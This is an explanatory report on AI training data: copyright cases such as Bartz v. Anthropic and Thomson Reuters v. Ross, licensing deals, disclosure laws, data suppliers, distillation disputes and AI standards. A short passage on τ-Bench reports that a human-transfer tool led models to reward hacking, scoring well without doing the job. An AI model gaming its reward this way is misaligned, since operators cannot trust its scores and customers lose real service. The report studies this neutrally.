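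The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not decide whether that would be fair use. He also left open whether a developer may download a pirated book, train on it and immediately delete it, because Anthropic had kept its copies even after deciding never to train on them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even though he did not need to rule on it.

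### About $3,000 a book

Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The group included only owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two of the pirate libraries, and only if they had registered the copyright in time. These limits reduced more than seven million files to 482,460 works.

US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic therefore risked having to pay between $362 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion:

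$1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 works ≈ $3,109 per work

Authors receive less than this. Lawyers' fees and costs come out of the fund first, and each 10% of the fund they take reduces the payment by about $311 a work. Authors and publishers of general-interest books then split the rest equally by default. A new judge approved the settlement in July 2026 but granted only part of the lawyers' request for fees and expenses (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

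In the settlement, the owners gave up claims against Anthropic for downloading and storing the listed books and training on them up to 25 August 2025, but they did not license future training. They can still sue if Claude reproduces their work. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had trained. The settlement sum equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

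### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same district. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria ruled that the downloading and the training were fair use, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Unlike Alsup, he assessed the downloads in light of the training that followed.

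Meta won mainly because the authors had little evidence of harm to their sales. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, but Chhabria rejected that argument as circular.

Chhabria thought a different argument, market dilution, would often succeed. A model trained on romance novels could help people produce thousands of new ones quickly and cheaply. Even if none of them copied a sentence from an existing book, together they could take many of its sales. The authors had barely raised this argument and offered no useful evidence for it.

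Alsup had dismissed the same idea by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also leads to competing books. Chhabria called that a poor comparison, because one child can't write an unlimited number of books. Chhabria has the stronger argument on the economics, but it is less clear that copyright law protects authors from competition by books that don't copy theirs. His ruling covers only the 13 authors, so others can sue Meta with better evidence.

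### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. Its decision of 29 September 2026 concerned Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions.

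*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross trained its AI legal search tool. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the great answers were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

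The court found that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could also have written its own questions from some ten million free court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's response on this point: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

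Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it returned only existing passages and created no new expression. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling doesn't bind the federal courts in California or New York, where most of the large AI cases are.

Lawyers still disagree about how far the reasoning reaches. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, Madigan argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning threatens companies such as OpenAI. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance criticised the court for protecting the headnotes at all. It said the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in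 only a few ways.

For generative AI, the ruling matters mainly because under it a court can consider the purpose of the finished product and need not treat training as a new purpose in itself. That helps Thomson Reuters against a legal search engine much more than it helps a novelist against a general chatbot, which has many uses besides replacing novels.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft may give the first major answer for chatbots. The Times sued in December 2023, and the court in New York later combined its case with those of other newspapers and authors. The Times showed examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles, and Alsup and Chhabria had no comparable evidence in their cases. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model to get those passages.

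Both sides have now argued over summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. By early November 2026 the judge had not decided, and the news publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Microsoft filed its own request for judgment (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The publishers replied that the technology companies want to copy entire articles freely (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

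The US government supports the developers and told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considered training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. A court could accept that distinction and give each side part of what it wants.

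At the usual minimum of $750 a work, damages for 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion. At the Bartz average, they would be about $34 billion, two-thirds of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. There would probably be far fewer awards than works, because the law treats a compilation as one work. If a newspaper issue counts as a compilation, its articles would share a single award.

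### Europe's opt-out

The EU has no general fair use doctrine, but its 2019 copyright directive contains exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Universities and museums may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Anyone else may do so for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner should make the reservation machine-readable, for example in robots.txt.

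This makes permission the default, so owners have to opt out by reserving their rights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. According to a recital in the Act, this duty should apply wherever they train their models. The meaning of "machine-readable" is still disputed. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets, partly because a ban written in ordinary English did not count as machine-readable in 2021.

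A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled on what the exception covers. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in the weights was itself copying. It reasoned that the exception allows copies made for analysis, but that a model that can repeat a song has kept more than the results of an analysis. It held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI could appeal.

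The High Court in London reached a different conclusion on 4 November 2025, ruling that the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, were not an infringing copy because they did not store the photographs used in training. Getty Images, a picture agency, had accused Stability of training the model on millions of Getty photographs. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over its watermark, which had appeared on some generated images. The judge later let Getty appeal on the copyright point.

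The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because GEMA proved that the model could reproduce particular works, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained its pictures. A developer can reduce the risk from the Munich ruling by removing duplicates before training and blocking outputs that match known lyrics. Under the London ruling, it can avoid much of the legal risk in Britain by training outside Britain.

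*Like Company v. Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. A Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training involves copying, whether the mining exception covers it, and whether the developer is responsible when an answer reproduces part of an article. The Court of Justice had not answered by the start of 2026. Its answers bind courts in every EU country, so they could overturn the Munich court's reasoning or extend it to the rest of the EU.

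### Who sells data, and for how much

Some copyright owners have sold licences without waiting for the courts to rule. The table lists prominent deals made between 2023 and 2025. Most prices come from press reports, because the contracts are confidential.

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer, publisher of *Bild* and *Politico* | OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros over three years | Training, and summaries in ChatGPT |
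| Reddit | Google | Early 2024 | About $60 million a year | Live access to users' posts |
| News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal* | OpenAI | May 2024 | Up to $250 million over five years, partly in OpenAI credits | Current and archived articles |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author | Training on older non-fiction, if the author agrees |
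| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, and excerpts in Amazon's products |
| Universal Music | Udio, a music generator | October 2025 | Not public | Recordings for a licensed service; settled a lawsuit |
| Warner Music | Suno, a music generator | November 2025 | Not public | Recordings for licensed models; settled a lawsuit |

These prices are small for a frontier developer. News Corp's deal is worth up to $50 million a year, or 0.1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The income can matter more to the seller. Reddit earned somewhat less than a tenth of its 2024 revenue from licensing.

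Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, so Reddit mostly sells convenient and reliable access. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for taking posts without paying, it relied on its user agreement and unfair competition law rather than copyright. A ruling that AI training is fair use would therefore not make Reddit's data free for developers.

News licences also cover more than training. Under a $250 million deal, OpenAI pays News Corp for new and old articles, for paywalled material, and for permission to show text to ChatGPT's users. A licence also removes the risk of a lawsuit. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the money is for training alone.

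HarperCollins charged $5,000 per book for three years of future use, while the Bartz settlement paid $3,109 per book, before fees, for past use alone. The two figures are surprisingly close, but HarperCollins chose which books to offer. The settlement covered almost half a million titles, and licences for many of them would probably have sold for less.

### Is the licensing argument circular?

Licence sales can affect a fair use case because courts consider whether the use harms the market for the work. If developers regularly pay for training data, an owner can argue that a company that took the same data without paying has harmed a real market. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said that available licensing should count against fair use.

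The judge who first ruled against Ross accepted a version of this argument. *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (Sookman, 2025) quotes a passage in which he considered "data to train legal AIs" an obvious potential market for headnotes. On appeal, Montgomery-Reeves based her summary of the holding on Ross's highly similar purpose and its aim of competing directly, and Brinsa found that Ross lost the market factor because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) therefore overstates the decision in saying that the appeals court went further than the first judge and ruled out fair use wherever a market for training data exists or is emerging.

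The objection is that the argument is circular. Owners can always say they lost a fee for the disputed use, but they are entitled to that fee only if the use isn't fair. Licences signed while the law is uncertain make this worse, because a developer may pay to avoid a lawsuit and the owner can then cite that payment as evidence that the next developer has to pay too. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees for this reason.

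Two decisions by the Second Circuit, which covers New York, partly resolve this problem. In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the lost licence fees against Texaco because publishers already had a practical way to sell photocopying licences, but it said such fees count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 2006 it allowed a publisher to reproduce Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band. The court found that use transformative, so the owner could not make lost fees count just by offering a licence.

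Together, these decisions make the fee argument depend on the purpose factor. Amazon's payments to the Times should carry little weight if the judge in the Times case finds training highly transformative, but they could matter a great deal if the judge finds it only slightly transformative. The existence of a licence market can also rebut developers' practical claim that buying permission would be impossible, but it can't show that they need permission.

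Claims of market dilution and direct substitution avoid the circularity because they concern lost sales of books, articles and subscriptions. A publisher with good evidence that readers cancelled subscriptions to use a chatbot would have a stronger case than one with only a list of licences.

### What developers must disclose

Owners can't sue or negotiate effectively if they don't know whether a developer used their work. Two laws require some disclosure.

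Under the EU's AI Act, developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 for older ones. In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and state whether they bought licences, whether they used customers' data and how they handled opt-outs. Large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

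The template doesn't require a list of individual works. It offers only three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. A large newspaper could probably find its website in the list of domains. A small publisher whose site wasn't listed couldn't rule out that the developer had copied it, and a novelist would learn almost nothing about whether the developer had used a pirated copy of a particular book.

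California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must list the sources or owners of the data, give the approximate amount, and state whether it includes copyrighted, purchased or personal material. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it.

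Developers have disclosed little under these laws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first California notices described their data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and information from users, without listing individual sites or books. Hugging Face, which trained a small model called SmolLM3, and the Swiss team behind Apertus published fuller summaries using the EU template. Both had already released most of their data or the means to rebuild it, so they had little left to keep secret.

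Lawsuits have revealed much more about training data. The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic obtained Anthropic's internal records, which showed what it had downloaded and from where. Lawyers then used the pirate libraries' catalogues to produce a searchable list of the books in the settlement. Without that list, hundreds of thousands of copyright owners would not have known that Anthropic owed them money.

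## Data made for training, and data taken from rival models

A crawler can collect thousands of finished contracts, but few of them come with the client's instructions, the lawyer's rejected drafts or a colleague's comments on the mistakes. Developers need that kind of material in post-training, when they teach a model to carry out requests. To get it, they pay experts to write and grade answers, and they build simulated tasks that software can score. They also save their users' conversations and have other models write examples.

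### One task, from commission to training

Experts write good answers, which the model learns to predict token by token. They also choose the better of two answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model that can score new answers by itself. Experts now also write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns. TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025) reported that Mercor, which supplies experts to developers, was moving towards rubrics for work that software can't easily mark, such as financial analysis.

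Suppose a developer orders 500 tasks from Mercor to make its model better at reviewing commercial leases. Mercor first has to find property lawyers. Every applicant does a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, according to Contrary Research. One lawyer then writes a request, attaches an invented lease with a hidden defect, and adds a rubric that awards four points for finding the defect, three for citing the right clause and three for proposing a lawful replacement. A second lawyer checks the task before Mercor delivers it.

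The developer's model answers the task several times, and another model scores each answer against the rubric. In one common method, the software then compares each score with the average. If four answers score 3, 4, 7 and 10, the average is 6 and the differences are −3, −2, +1 and +4. The software adjusts the first model's weights to make the two answers above the average more likely and the two below it less likely, with the largest change for the answer that scored 10. The developer can reuse the task to train later models without paying the lawyer again.

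The developer usually ends up owning the training task. US freelancers generally own the copyright in their work until they sign it away, and the data suppliers that hire them normally require this by contract. The supplier then passes the rights to the developer that ordered the task. If the supplier had the task written for its own catalogue, it may instead keep the rights and license the task to several developers. Either way, the freelancer has no claim on the model or its profits.

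Mercor's experts have earned more than $85 an hour on average, and contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend, according to the research firm Sacra. A lawyer who spent six hours on the task would earn about $510 at that rate, and the developer would pay between $730 and $850. All 500 tasks would cost about $400,000.

### Simulated tasks

Software can score some work without a rubric, for example by checking whether a program runs correctly or a customer received the right refund. Developers build simulated workplaces for this purpose, with tools the model can use and invented records.

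*τ*-Bench is a simulation in which a model works in customer service for an airline or a shop. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained models on 500 of its shop tasks, with a second model playing the customer. It then tested the trained models on 115 other shop tasks, and on 50 airline tasks to see whether the skills carried over to a different business.

They had to remove the tool for transferring a customer to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended job. A model that learns to do this in training may do it with real customers. The people who write the scoring rule therefore influence a model's behaviour, and they often work for an outside supplier.

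### The suppliers and their workers

Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 without outside investors. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025 and that Chen owned 75% of the company. Wikiwand's *Surge AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers. Surge's better-known competitor, Scale AI, had revenue of $870 million in 2024. Mercor's revenue reached an annualised $500 million in September 2025.

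Handshake began as a job site for graduates. Its annualized revenue from AI training is now nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. That figure is gross, so it includes what Handshake pays its workers.

Companies that supply training data have few large customers. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that financial documents showed Mercor relied heavily on the companies that build AI models. A developer that ends a project can therefore hurt its supplier badly, and the workers usually lose their income at once because they are contractors with no guaranteed hours.

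Pay for producing training data varies widely. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a company called Sama. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers can earn more than $100 an hour. Contractors in California have sued both Scale and Surge, arguing that the companies should have treated them as employees.

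Suppliers also hold sensitive information about their workers and customers. Mercor has confirmed a breach of contractors' records, according to YesPress. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents, including confidential work for Meta, Google and xAI, open to anyone with the link. A competitor can learn from such documents which skills a developer is trying to improve.

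### What Meta got for $14.3 billion

Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in June 2025 for $14.3 billion, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI group.

Meta's competitors quickly moved their business away from Scale. OpenAI stopped using it because of the conflict of interest (TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B revenue* (2025)). Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, equal to 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue, but prepared to leave. Both companies feared that Scale's work for them could expose their research, and Surge gained their business, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Scale cut 14% of its employees in July. Surge was soon seeking up to $1 billion from investors, helped by Scale's "customer exodus" (OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge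 AI seeks up to $1 billion*, summarising Reuters).

If Meta hoped to control its competitors' supply of training data, the purchase failed within weeks. OpenAI and Google could hire similar experts through Surge or Mercor, and Meta kept buying from both. Replacing a supplier of chips and data centres is much harder, because a developer may wait years for new capacity. Meta did hire Wang and some of his colleagues, which may have been the main reason for the deal.

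### Training on users' conversations

Developers with popular products get data from users' conversations without having to buy it. These conversations show what people ask for and when they reject an answer. The table compares the four companies' defaults for consumer accounts with those for business accounts and the application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use a model.

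| Company | Consumer accounts | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on conversations unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Users must choose whether to allow training | Not covered by the consumer training setting |
| Google | Trains on conversations while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | No training on Workspace content without permission |
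| Meta | Trains on conversations with Meta AI, and most users can't opt out | No training on the standard API; training on a discounted version |

The OpenAI entry applies to paid Plus and Pro plans as well as free accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic introduced its present system in 2025, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. *Does Anthropic train on your data?* quotes the terms as permitting training "unless you opt out", so the legal wording is closer to OpenAI's than the sign-up screen suggests.

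Opting out of training doesn't cover every conversation. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out (OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic can use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models its safety team relies on (Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*). At Google, human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them (Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026).

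Meta gives individuals the least choice over whether their data is used to train AI. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that Americans still couldn't, although Meta excluded their private messages on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Businesses get better terms because many would refuse to buy a service that might learn from their clients' files. Meta charges for this protection. Tunguz reported in *The ads model reimagines AI APIs* that Meta's standard API costs $1.25 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.25 per million tokens it writes. A customer that lets Meta train on its data pays $0.10 and $0.20 instead. A business that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million would pay $2,100 at the standard price or $140 with training allowed, saving $1,960 a month, or about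 $1.60 per million tokens sent or received.

### Learning from another model's answers

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, writes in the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that synthetic data became useful in post-training only once models were about as capable as GPT-4. Earlier models made too many mistakes to teach or supervise others. He says leading models now need synthetic data.

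In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model that learns from its answers is the student. In the original version, described by Google researchers in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Its error on each token is:

−(*q*₁ log *p*₁ + *q*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Here each *q* is the teacher's probability for one possible token and each *p* is the student's. Customers of a commercial model normally can't see all the *q* values, but they can still train a student on the teacher's text, using the same −log *p* error as in pre-training.

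A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that initially solved 0.76% of a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised it to 52% to 55%. The reasoning helped much less on a harder set, where the student scored 12% to 16% with it and 11% without it.

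Developers mainly use contracts to stop competitors from distilling their models. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a developer probably can't copyright answers its model writes unaided. A copyright claim would also be hard to reconcile with developers' argument that training on other people's text is fair use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms therefore restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

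A contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that opened its account under a false name. Developers can close suspicious accounts or hide their models' reasoning, as Google did with Gemini. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argued that stopping distillation completely looks almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models.

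### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

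They advised American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

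The ministry's charge of a double standard is only partly fair. Hsiao (2026) found in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers do build on Chinese models. But the Chinese companies published those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use they complain about.

American and Chinese sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, cited a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one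 early project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Interconnects estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, compared with 20 billion in a similar stage of training for Olmo 3, an open American model. MiniMax could have gained a lot from its share, but DeepSeek's was too small to matter much. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service.

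In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that copied answers are most useful when a developer starts work in a new area. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the student model must make its own attempts, which a teacher model can't supply and which take most of the computing power at that stage. Lambert also thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably arrived too late to influence Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies later claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but their public document did not include evidence that would settle whether it had.

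Some of the agencies' dates are also hard to reconcile. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither model was available until later in 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 that January. Data from them might have gone into later updates, but it can't explain R1's original success. There is much stronger public evidence that distillation saved some Chinese developers time and money, especially in coding, than that their progress depends on it.

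### Who may learn from whom

Many writers and publishers consider these complaints hypocritical, because the same developers trained on other people's work without asking. In *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital made the related complaint that American companies may learn from Chinese open models but not from the outputs of GPT or Claude, which Chinese developers allegedly use anyway.

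Anthropic, as quoted by Interconnects, answers that distillation is legitimate when a developer distills its own models, but illicit when a competitor uses it to acquire another company's capabilities cheaply. Anthropic also pointed to the fraudulent accounts and the broken terms of service. The fraud does distinguish this kind of distillation from crawling a public website. The broken terms distinguish it less, since OpenAI reportedly transcribed YouTube videos despite YouTube's terms.

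The complaint about cheap competition also resembles the market dilution argument that authors can make against developers. Developers can ask courts to punish fraud without contradicting themselves, but they will find it harder to argue that learning from a competitor's published work is fair only when they do it.

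## Standards bodies and the legal force of standards

Technical standards can set rules for a whole industry if a law or a large customer rewards companies for following them, whereas a contract such as OpenAI's terms of use binds only the companies that agree to it. The committees that write standards often include employees of the affected companies. The EU has a formal procedure for giving a standard legal force, but has not yet used it for frontier models.

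### From proposal to publication

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. A new standard usually goes through six stages:

1. A national body or an existing committee proposes a topic. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least four or five must promise experts.
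2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. National bodies send comments on the draft, and the working group answers them.
4. In the enquiry, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send further comments.
5. They vote on the final text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and national bodies sell copies of it.

To pass the enquiry, a draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating members voted and 22 approved, the draft would fail despite 73% support, because the eight votes against would be more than a quarter of the total.

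Experts normally join through a national body, which may charge their employer a membership fee. The employer also pays for their time and travel. A multinational company can join in every country where it has a branch, as a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC explained in *Bias baked in* (2025), a critical study of AI standards by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory.

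Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, use similar stages. They set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. To pass a formal vote, a text needs approval from at least 55% of the national bodies voting, and the countries of those that approve must have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries voting. Four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups can join the discussions but can't vote. A third European body, ETSI, lets companies join directly, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*. The European Commission left ETSI out of its AI work, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained too much influence there.

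### Who runs the standards bodies

Some of the other organisations that write rules for AI are government agencies, and some belong to the developers.

| Body | Who decides | Who pays | Main work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Experts' employers, members and buyers of standards | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | The same, plus EU grants | Standards for the EU's AI Act |
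| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US Commerce Department | US government | AI Risk Management Framework |
| China's TC260 | A committee under the state standards administration | Chinese government and participating organisations | Security requirements for generative AI |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Member developers | Reports on safety practices |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Member companies and the programmers who run its projects | Member companies | Ways to connect models to other software |

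NIST published its framework in 2023 to help organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. Companies can use as much of it as they like. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI works with developers on voluntary standards and tests some of their models, but it can't order a company to change a model.

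TC260's requirements are much more specific. Under the 2024 version, a developer had to check at least 1,000 answers by hand and find at least 90% of them acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it sets out what developers are to test for China's mandatory security assessment.

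Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic gave the new foundation the Model Context Protocol, a common way for models to use outside tools and data. No law requires developers to support the protocol, but a model without it may be unable to use thousands of existing tools. Standards like this spread because they are useful, while safety standards usually cost money to follow, so developers usually need another incentive to adopt them.

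### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt it. The first three clauses cover scope and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the management system covers and whose interests they affect |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
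| 6. Planning | Set objectives, assess risks and effects on people and society, and choose controls |
| 7. Support | Provide enough resources, train staff and keep records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when something important changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit the system and report to senior managers |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system |

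An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where training data came from and giving users a way to report problems. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

An organisation that wants an ISO certificate hires an outside auditor, because ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The auditor reads the organisation's records, interviews staff and checks that they follow the procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one.

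The certificate covers a company's management process because the standard sets no limit on what the company's models may do. Suppose two developers test how often their models give useful help with a cyberattack, and one accepts a rate of 1% while the other accepts 10%. Both could pass the audit if they set their limits through a proper risk assessment, ran the tests and acted on the results. The auditor wouldn't need to test either model. A certificate is still some evidence that a company keeps records and has named people responsible for risks, which would make a later investigation easier.

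### From a committee's text to a legal presumption

The EU can give a standard more legal force than a certificate does. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard for a particular law. If the Commission approves the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still challenge the company, but they need evidence that it has broken the law.

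Companies can prove compliance without following a harmonised standard. Few want to, because they would have to work out for themselves what a vague requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy means and then persuade a regulator that they were right.

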